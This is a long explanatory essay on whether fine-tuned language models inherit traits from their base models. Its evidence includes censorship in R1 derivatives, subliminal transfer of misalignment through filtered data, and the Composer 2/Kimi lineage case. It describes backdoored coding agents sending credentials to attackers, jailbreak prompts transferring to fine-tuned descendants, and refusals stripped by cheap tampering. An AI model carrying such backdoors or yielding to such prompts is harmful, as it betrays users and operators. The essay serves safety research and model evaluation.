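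In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of censorship in what appears to be one of the same distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned for reasoning. They prompted the model to list sensitive topics, then counted a topic as forbidden if the model declined at least half of the requests about it. Several of the forbidden topics involved criticism of the Chinese Communist Party.

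Different methods explain part of the disagreement. Rager and colleagues searched for the topics that the model refused most, whereas Naseh and colleagues averaged over everything that R1 censored, so the model could refuse a few topics and still have an average rate of 0.15%. But Rager and colleagues also describe the model stopping its reasoning immediately and then refusing, which Naseh and colleagues never saw in the 70B Llama version. The two groups may have run the model with different settings.

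The distilled models took their weights from Qwen and Llama, so they can't show what happens when a derived model starts from R1's weights. The search company Perplexity made such a model, R1-1776, by training R1 further on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics. R1-1776 censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes other projects that reduced R1's political refusals by editing or compressing its weights, and concludes that the censorship is "partly editable".

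However, the censorship may have been suppressed rather than erased. Rager and colleagues found that a 70B version of R1-1776 was robust to censorship at full precision, but political refusals returned when they rounded its weights to 8 bits. Rounding adds no information about Chinese politics, so some tendency to refuse must have remained in the weights.

R1-1776 is also evidence only about fine-tuning intended to remove censorship. If a hospital fine-tuned R1 on medical records, the data would do little to oppose political refusals directly, though the refusals might weaken anyway, as safety refusals often do. Running Naseh and colleagues' prompts before and after such fine-tuning would test this.

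### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Naseh and colleagues' Qwen model learned censorship from visibly censored answers. A trait can also pass from a teacher model to a student through data that show no sign of it, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The new model chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% before training.

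Misalignment also passed this way. A student model trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A toy example shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for owls is w₂. Raising the teacher's w₂ by 0.1 also raises its output on number tasks by 0.1. A student with the original weights is then trained to match that output. Training raises each of the student's weights by 0.05, so its preference for owls rises by half as much as the teacher's did, without any data about owls.

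The same reasoning applies to large networks. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small training step, of size η, to match those outputs, its weights change by

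**Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T**

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

**Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0**

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student from another base model, because it has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons. In the toy example, that student's preference for owls may depend on weights that number tasks don't affect.

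The calculation covers one small step in which the student copies the teacher's numerical outputs. The student models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments took many steps and trained on sampled text, so the calculation makes their result plausible but does not guarantee it for every trait.

Because of subliminal learning, filtering a teacher's text may not stop unwanted traits from passing to a student that shares its base model. R1's distilled models started from different weights than R1, so they probably could not pick up its censorship this way. That and the scarcity of censored answers in their training data may have helped keep censorship out.

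### Attacks that work on a model's descendants

Derived models can also inherit weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal, such as vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are worded to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Anyone can search for such prompts on an open-weight model, and a prompt that works there may also work on a company's private fine-tuned version.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial prompts found on a chat model also work on its fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned several open-weight chat models, each on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code or mathematics, then used an automated search to find adversarial prompts for 100 harmful requests on each original model. The prompts transferred significantly better to fine-tuned versions of the model they were found on than to versions of unrelated models.

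The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so a standard refusal test would not have revealed the weakness. Tan and colleagues could also use the original model's internal activations to partly predict which prompts would transfer. This suggests that fine-tuning left the relevant internal patterns largely intact.

They used those patterns to develop a stronger attack. On five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, 68% to 81% of its prompts worked on both the original and the derived model. These figures show how serious the inherited weakness can be, but without a comparison with unrelated models, they don't show how much of the success is due to ancestry. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, a single pass through the data at a low learning rate. Heavier training might make the prompts transfer less well.

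*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* argues that vulnerabilities spread from parent to child but not from child to parent. This is true of flaws that first arise during the child's fine-tuning. But if the parent already had the weakness, a prompt that an attacker finds on one child may also work on the parent and its other children.

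## What decides whether a property survives?

Any effect fine-tuning has on an older property is a side effect of learning the new task. Its size depends mostly on whether the new task and the property rely on the same weights, and on how much training changes the model. Earlier training also matters, because two models that score the same before fine-tuning can lose very different amounts during it.

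### One step of fine-tuning

Suppose a loss L_P measures how badly a model reproduces some property, such as refusing a harmful request or carrying out a backdoor's hidden action. The gradient g_P records how quickly L_P rises as each weight increases, and g_T does the same for the loss on the new task. One step of fine-tuning subtracts ηg_T from the weights θ, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the property becomes approximately

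**L_P(θ − ηg_T) ≈ L_P(θ) − η(g_P · g_T)**

The inner product g_P · g_T multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients are aligned, and a training step on the task also strengthens the property. If it is negative, the gradients are opposed, and the step weakens the property. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal, and the step leaves the property unchanged.

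The numbers in this example are invented. A model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and g_P is (2, 1). The property is giving a particular answer, which the model does with 90% probability, so the loss is 0.105.

| Gradient of the new task | Inner product | Loss on the property after one step | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), aligned | 3 | 0.075 | 92.7% |
| (1, −2), orthogonal | 0 | 0.105 | 90.0% |
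| (−1, −1), opposed | −3 | 0.135 | 87.3% |

A single step has little effect, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of them. If the gradients stayed the same for 50 steps that opposed the property, the probability would fall to 20%.

The property's initial strength also matters. Suppose two models each choose between the same two answers and always give the more probable one. If the first model starts with 90% probability on its answer and the second with 67%, it takes 20 training steps toward the other answer to change the first model's response, but only 10 to change the second's. Before fine-tuning, both models give the same answer every time, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the difference.

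Zhan and colleagues derived the same equation for their backdoored coding agents. When they varied a backdoor's strength and held its compatibility with the new data roughly constant, the weakest versions worked 23% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest worked up to 95% of the time.

The equation also suggests why fine-tuning may leave a rarely triggered behaviour alone. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient from one example is δxᵀ, where δ describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. For that layer, the inner product of the two gradients is

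**g_P · g_T = (δ_P · δ_T)(x_P · x_T)**

If a trigger activates units that stay inactive on ordinary text, x_P · x_T is close to zero. Training on ordinary text then barely affects the behaviour in that layer, even if the desired outputs are completely different.

A trigger is only part of the input, though. The rest of a triggered coding session looks like any other, and training on ordinary sessions reinforces ordinary commands. This may be why the new data opposed the backdoor in all three of Zhan and colleagues' models, although none of it contained the trigger. The opposition was weakest in the 7B model, which kept the most of its backdoor. But that model's backdoor was also the strongest to begin with, and three models are too few to tell whether weaker opposition or initial strength explains why more of it survived.

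### Where the approximation fails

The equation describes one small step. That step changes both gradients, so a task that was orthogonal to a property may not stay orthogonal.

There is a further problem if the model has learned the property very well. Training has then brought L_P close to a minimum, where g_P is almost zero, so the equation predicts almost no change whatever the new task is. The damage comes from a second-order term instead:

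**increase in L_P ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ**

Here Δ is the total change in the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_P, and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. Moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage. When κ is high, even a short move is harmful.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain why harmless data can damage refusals. They assume that refusals depend on a few directions with high curvature, and that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

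**Δ(t) ≈ −tg_T + ½t²H_Tg_T**

where H_T contains the second derivatives of the new task's loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not, because the curvature of the new task bends the path. The drift into the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the drift, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

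The derivation is more convincing as a possible mechanism than as a general law. It covers only early training, and it assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this bending, which takes too much computation for a large model, but they confirmed in models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights that the curvature for safe answers is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in those directions. Under full fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it failed for one selection of Alpaca examples and was unreliable for LoRA.

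They call the damage inevitable under their assumptions. But in the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data barely reduced refusals, so the drift must sometimes be too small to matter.

A model's behaviour can also change before its internal representations do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training. A suppressed property could therefore be erased if fine-tuning continues long enough.

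### Learning something early

Whether a property survives fine-tuning depends partly on when the model learned it. Feng and colleagues, whose experiment with music and chemistry appeared in the opening section, pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on music or instructions, and then fine-tuned them on a different subject. Their main models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A version with a billion weights gave similar results.

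The pretraining data for some models also included the post-training material, at most once. Post-training continued until it stopped bringing improvement, so the models scored almost the same at that point. Early exposure to the material reduced later forgetting in all four combinations of subjects, across a wide range of training settings.

Those models had seen more of the material, which could have explained the difference. So Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model saw each music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving texts into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better after they had also learned chemistry. Feng and colleagues place the best split somewhere between putting all the texts in pretraining and putting them all in post-training. A developer who releases the version that scores highest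 right after post-training could therefore be choosing one that does worse after further training.

One explanation uses a simplified network with two linear layers. The strength of each feature is the product of two numbers, a and b, one from each layer. The training step for a is proportional to b, and the step for b is proportional to a, so if both are zero, neither can grow. If pretraining includes no music, for example, features that only music needs start post-training at zero and stay there. The network can then get better at music only by adjusting features it shares with other subjects, and later training on chemistry overwrites those adjustments.

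With a little music in pretraining, a model can start to learn the specialised features. If music makes up a share α of the data and a feature has strength β in music, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is αβ, so a small share may be enough if β is large. Post-training can then build on the feature. Chemistry never activates it, so this is the orthogonal case from the earlier example.

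A real network can probably form some new features during post-training, so the contrast may be smaller than the theory implies. But the theory fits other findings. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in pretraining were harder to remove than facts learned in fine-tuning, and Tice and colleagues found that most of the effect of pretraining on stories about AI survived post-training.

Developers can also make post-training itself more durable. Mixing in 1% of general web text, or randomly switching off units during training (dropout), further reduced forgetting in the small models. In the larger model, the web text did less to protect the post-trained skill but still helped preserve general knowledge. Feng and colleagues used only supervised learning in the last stage, so it is unclear whether early exposure protects as well against reinforcement learning.

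### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested how the last text a model sees in pretraining affects it. They took a model with a billion weights that had trained on 49 billion tokens, made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from its own source. One copy received ordinary web text. Another received safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

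All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they differed by only about one percentage point in refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train them to give more helpful answers. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 32.2 points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 points in the copy with safety text.

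The gap was wider after reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The copy with web text lost 16.9 points and the copy with safety text lost 6.1, although both learned the task equally well.

The protection does not seem to come from the model copying stock refusals in the extra text. Text about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit.

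The order of the training text mattered a great deal. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points across three tests when the safety text came after 500 million tokens of filtered web text, and by 35.9 points when the same safety text came first. The theory of specialised features doesn't easily explain this difference, because web text should have left those features largely untouched. A short block of safety text may not produce the same features as material spread throughout pretraining, but neither experiment tested both approaches.

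The effect may also be hard to reproduce in a large model. On one measure, the protection was 9.1 points when the extra safety text equalled about 1% of earlier training. It fell to 3.0 points, with a lot of variation between runs, when the same text followed 504 billion tokens of training, and to 0.5 points after 4 trillion. If the protection depends on that percentage, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1% of 4 trillion.

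The extra safety text mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse. The copy with that text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

### Choosing pretraining settings that reduce forgetting

Developers can also make a model less sensitive to later changes without altering its data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reduce the curvature κ. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights that still work well after the worst small change:

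**minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), for all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ**

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. In practice, each training step first moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

The largest improvement came in a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. For the same performance on code, its loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, which is 80% less forgetting. The improvement was smaller when the fine-tuning data were closer to the pretraining data.

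Researchers trained a model with a billion weights on 4 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then used SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to four bits.

Changing the learning rate also helped. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of pretraining. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave a 60-million-weight model the best score before fine-tuning, but lowering it over only the last 5% led to less forgetting. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

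Watts and colleagues measured general performance, not particular properties such as refusals. Lower curvature should help preserve whatever a model learned in pretraining, which might include memorized private text or a backdoor as well as useful knowledge.

### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader explanation, the elasticity hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses far more data than post-training.

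Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. A model with limited capacity compresses the whole collection best by favouring its largest part. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to stretching two springs joined end to end:

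**F ∝ |D_i| · ΔKL_i**

In this comparison, the size of a dataset, |D_i|, corresponds to a spring's stiffness. ΔKL_i is the change in how far the model's predictions are from the dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model would move 10,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data.

The theorem describes a model trained on the old and new data together. Fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so its loss does not reward the model for continuing to fit the pretraining text. The theorem therefore does not directly cover fine-tuning, which it is meant to explain, and support for the hypothesis depends heavily on the experiments.

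In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to alignment. But some of the differences were tiny, and an earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict.

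Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. This "rebound" was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The fast fall can happen without a pull towards pretraining, because the new examples oppose the old ones. When a model chooses between two answers and gives the new one a probability p, the training push on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. A strongly trained model might start with p at 1%, for a push of 0.99, while a weakly trained one might start at 40%, for a push of 0.6. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes reversion mainly to examples with large gradients,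 which fits this simpler explanation as well as it fits elasticity. However, large gradients do not readily explain why the more strongly trained models ended lower.

The effect of longer pretraining could also be explained by more fragile weights, which would make post-training easier to undo without pulling the model in any particular direction. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile under later updates. Watts and colleagues saw the same in their conventionally trained models, which forgot more of their pretraining as the number of pretraining tokens grew. If more pretraining data created a stronger pull, abilities learned in pretraining should become more durable instead.

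The earlier sections contain evidence for and against elasticity. The Llama model stopped reciting books after instruction tuning but started again after fine-tuning on other books, and refusals often weaken after harmless training. However, Tice and colleagues' models mostly kept their post-training behaviour through further fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' test with 100 harmless examples gave mixed results. A Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples lost more of its refusals than the released model, as expected from rebound, but one trained on about 10,000 extra examples lost less.

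Elasticity therefore describes some outcomes reasonably well but is a poor general rule. Post-training may often be easier to undo because it makes a small change that depends on sensitive directions, not because pretraining pulls the model back.

### Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and adapters

Training methods differ in how far they move a model, although distance in the weights is not the best measure of this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for both supervised and reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on six benchmarks of abilities the original model already had. With reinforcement learning, those scores hardly changed as the model improved at the new task, but with supervised learning they fell substantially.

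The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how much the model's answers had changed on the new task alone. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

**KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) ÷ π(y)]**

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to an answer y. A curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

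An invented example shows why reinforcement learning may change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. A model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove C and keep the proportions of the other two, giving A 71% and B 29%. If a supervised dataset contains only B, the model learns to give B every time. Both resulting models are always right, but the divergence from the original is 0.36 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

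According to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, reinforcement learning keeps the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), as small as possible. In the image experiment, this divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as the one used for those two figures, explaining 93% of the variation.

Whether a property survives seems to depend mainly on whether the model is trained on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that reinforces the model's correct answers without penalising wrong ones, and it behaved much like full reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing answers.

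The choice of teacher can have a similar effect. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model that had both trained on answers written by another Qwen model. Forgetting was much broader in the Gemma student than in the Qwen student, whose answers were probably closer to the teacher's from the start. On one test of unfamiliar science questions, the Qwen student even beat its counterparts trained with reinforcement learning.

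*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with supervised learning than with reinforcement learning, across several model families and sizes. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well. The explanation is less settled. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of an earlier skill even though it changed the model's outputs more, as measured by KL divergence. It also preserved more of the internal components that the earlier skill relied on.

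Reinforcement learning does not reliably protect refusals either. Lu and colleagues' copy with web text refused fewer harmful requests after learning simple arithmetic, even though the training penalised large changes in its answers. The proof mentioned earlier predicts no decline when the reward is unrelated to safety, as it appeared to be here. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, so their results provide little evidence about refusals.

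Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit the form of the change to the model's weights rather than its size. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model learned several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But average final accuracy across the tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so the adapters also learned less.

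Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that comparisons like this overstate LoRA's advantage. They tried a range of learning rates on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B and saved versions throughout training. Full fine-tuning could learn at least as much as LoRA while forgetting less, as long as it used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. The earlier finding that LoRA forgets less came from comparing each method at the learning rate that taught the new task best. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning both learn and forget less.

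Adapter size has a similarly mixed effect. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found more forgetting with larger adapters, while Liu and colleagues found that larger ones offered a better balance between learning and forgetting. Both can be true if larger adapters also learn more. Sawada and Goyal (2026) report in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that adapters often use much less capacity than their nominal size suggests.

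For someone who wants to keep a property, the learning rate and the source of the training answers may therefore matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. How far the weights move is, by itself, a poor predictor of forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, it explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, even when they counted changes that mattered for the old task more heavily. That weighting resembles the distance-times-curvature formula, so the weak result suggests the formula often fails over a whole training run.

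### How well the explanations fit each property

The first-order account fits most of the backdoor results, since data that opposed the hidden behaviour removed it much faster than ordinary text did. It does not explain why, in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a trigger's position reversed when the attacker's and developer's data overlapped. It also does not explain why one backdoor grew stronger during reinforcement learning that never included the trigger.

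The layer equation also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that unlearning lasts longer when it changes the minor directions. It is harder to explain why plain Wikipedia text restored knowledge of biology after unlearning with RMU, since the two kinds of text should have little in common. High curvature could be the reason, as it might be for refusals, but this explanation needs testing.

The first-order account does worst at explaining damage to safety training, since even the examples that conflicted least with safety did a lot of damage in Guo and colleagues' test. Curvature explains that result better, but it is no better at explaining why maths problems weakened refusals so much more than film reviews did in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. Film reviews may have had less effect because their labels are too short to change how the model begins a longer answer.

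Opposed gradients would explain the suspected competition between old and new licence notices in StarCoder2. They less easily explain why the 7B version recovered some of its lost passages as fine-tuning continued. Recall fell and then recovered, so the effect of the new data must have changed direction during training, and none of these explanations predicts when that will happen.

Watermarks and the order of hidden units are easier to explain. Fine-tuning on almost any ordinary text weakens a watermark, because the text lacks the watermark's bias. The order of hidden units survives because reordering them would not lower the loss on any dataset.

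The first-order account applies almost directly to subliminal learning, in which traits pass from one model to another through unrelated data. Curvature may also help explain why political refusals returned when researchers rounded the weights of R1-1776, since even a small change like rounding can do a lot of damage where curvature is high. But none of the explanations accounts for Tice and colleagues' strangest result, that a model trained on stories about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary model.

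## What can a model's ancestry tell the people who use it?

Testing a model for every property covered so far would take more time and expertise than many companies have, so some rely on its ancestry. They may trust a fine-tuned model because its base did well in safety tests, or avoid it because they distrust the base model's developer. Either way, they are using lineage-based trust, which means applying a judgement about a known base model to an untested derived model.

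Knowing a model's ancestry helps users decide what to test but is a poor reason to skip the tests. For example, they can learn a lot from it about memorized text, but almost nothing about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### From a known base to an untested descendant

How much ancestry reveals about a flaw depends on two probabilities. Let s be the chance that a flaw in the base model survives fine-tuning, and n the chance that fine-tuning introduces the flaw when the base model doesn't have it. If b is the probability that the base model has the flaw, the probability that the derived model has it is

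**P = b × s + (1 − b) × n**

If a derived model is equally likely to have a flaw whether or not its base model has it, knowing the base doesn't help predict the flaw. The more the probability differs between the two cases, the more knowing the base helps.

A good base model doesn't guarantee that models fine-tuned from it will refuse harmful requests. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals in every version they tested, but most refusals survived when they used LoRA. A buyer who knows only the name of the base model can't tell which of these cases applies.

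Knowing that a model came from a suspect base can be just as misleading, because later training may have removed the problem. After Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship, the new version did not censor its answers to any of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues tested.

Ancestry is more informative about backdoors, because fine-tuning on ordinary data is very unlikely to create one. Suppose, for illustration, that one base model in 100 has a backdoor, half of all backdoors survive fine-tuning, and one fine-tuner in 1,000 adds a new one. A derived model then has about a 0.6% chance of containing a backdoor. If somebody demonstrates a backdoor in its base model, the chance rises to 50%.

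But people usually suspect a base model because of who made it, without anyone having found a flaw. If distrust of the developer raises b from 1% to 5%, the derived model's chance of having a backdoor rises from 0.6% to 2.6%. This more than fourfold increase could well justify extra testing, but the model still very probably has no backdoor.

### Composer 2

Users can't reason this way if the base model is secret. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding benchmark, up from 44.2 for its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company did not disclose that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

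The origin became public within days. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, while the congressional report discussed below credits an independent developer. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog," and promised to name the base of the next model. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others.

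Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest. If he meant computation, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, which is far more additional training than in most of the experiments described so far. Such heavy retraining probably removes more than a light fine-tune does. But the amount of training is still a poor guide to what survives, since Llemma's ancestry was still visible in its weights after 750 billion further tokens, while 100 examples were enough to undo refusals in Llama.

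The kind of training data matters too. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained Composer 2 only on code, which would do little to directly counter a political bias, for example. Composer 2's good coding scores are not evidence for or against such a bias.

Disclosure would have helped customers mainly by telling them what to look for. Tan and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that work on a model tend to work on its fine-tuned versions too, so a security team that knew about Kimi, and not just the Cursor name, would have had reason to try prompts already known to work on Kimi.

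### What the House committees found

Composer 2 soon drew the attention of Congress. In April, the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to Anysphere and to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The chairmen told Airbnb that American firms adopting Chinese open-weight models "are importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

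The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. In the foreword, the chairmen warn that companies can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". The experiments support a weaker claim: derived models keep some of the original's behaviour, and how much they keep depends on the behaviour and the later training.

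The committees' best-documented findings are about how widely American companies use these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes an Airbnb assistant, built on a customised Qwen model, that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so one can learn little about such use from spending records.

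Finding 5 of the report, the closest to the question of inheritance, is that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees also cite tests of the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Someone cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

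The result on insecure code is a good reason to test derived coding models. A standard coding benchmark could easily miss the problem because its prompts don't mention politics. But the researchers tested the Chinese models themselves, so we can only infer how Composer 2 or any other derived product behaves until somebody runs the same prompts on it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure may not hold for derived models either, because fine-tuning could raise or lower it.

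The Zhipu result is evidence that few of a model's refusals survive tampering. Assuming a model without safety training would refuse nothing, the persistence of the Zhipu model's refusals was only about 0.03 to 0.06. This is a serious problem with releasing a capable model's weights, but it isn't specific to Chinese models. Tampering also worked on Meta's Llama models in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

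### The case for using a suspect base

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that avoids models with Chinese ancestry may therefore have to pay more or accept a weaker model, and it also needs to test the replacement.

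The companies also have some protection. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees acknowledge substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its user changes it, so tests of it remain valid longer than tests of an online service whose operator can update the model at any time.

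Hosting a model in the United States doesn't remove a backdoor from its weights. The harm a backdoor could cause depends on what the model can do. A model that summarises support calls could write misleading summaries, while a coding agent with access to credentials could send them to an attacker, as Zhan and colleagues' backdoored agents did.

The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would help buyers identify the models behind a product. The committees also recommend systematically evaluating Chinese models and banning their use in federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure.

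Banning a model solely because of its ancestry can make sense where a hidden backdoor would be disastrous, because testing can't rule one out. The case for a ban is much weaker for ordinary products, such as a tool that summarises complaints. Systematic evaluation would be more useful for these, provided that it covers derived models as well as their bases.

### Ancestry beyond the weights

A rule about Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Composer 2 would probably count, since its weights started from Moonshot's. DeepSeek's distilled 70B model is harder to classify, because its weights came from Meta's Llama and its later training text came from DeepSeek's R1. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports that Cisco's research found that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model depends on and what behaviour it has inherited.

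Chinese models may have American ancestors as well. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok without permission. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that Moonshot used output from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series that includes Composer 2's base. If so, Composer 2 may be indirectly descended from GPT-4o through Kimi's training text.

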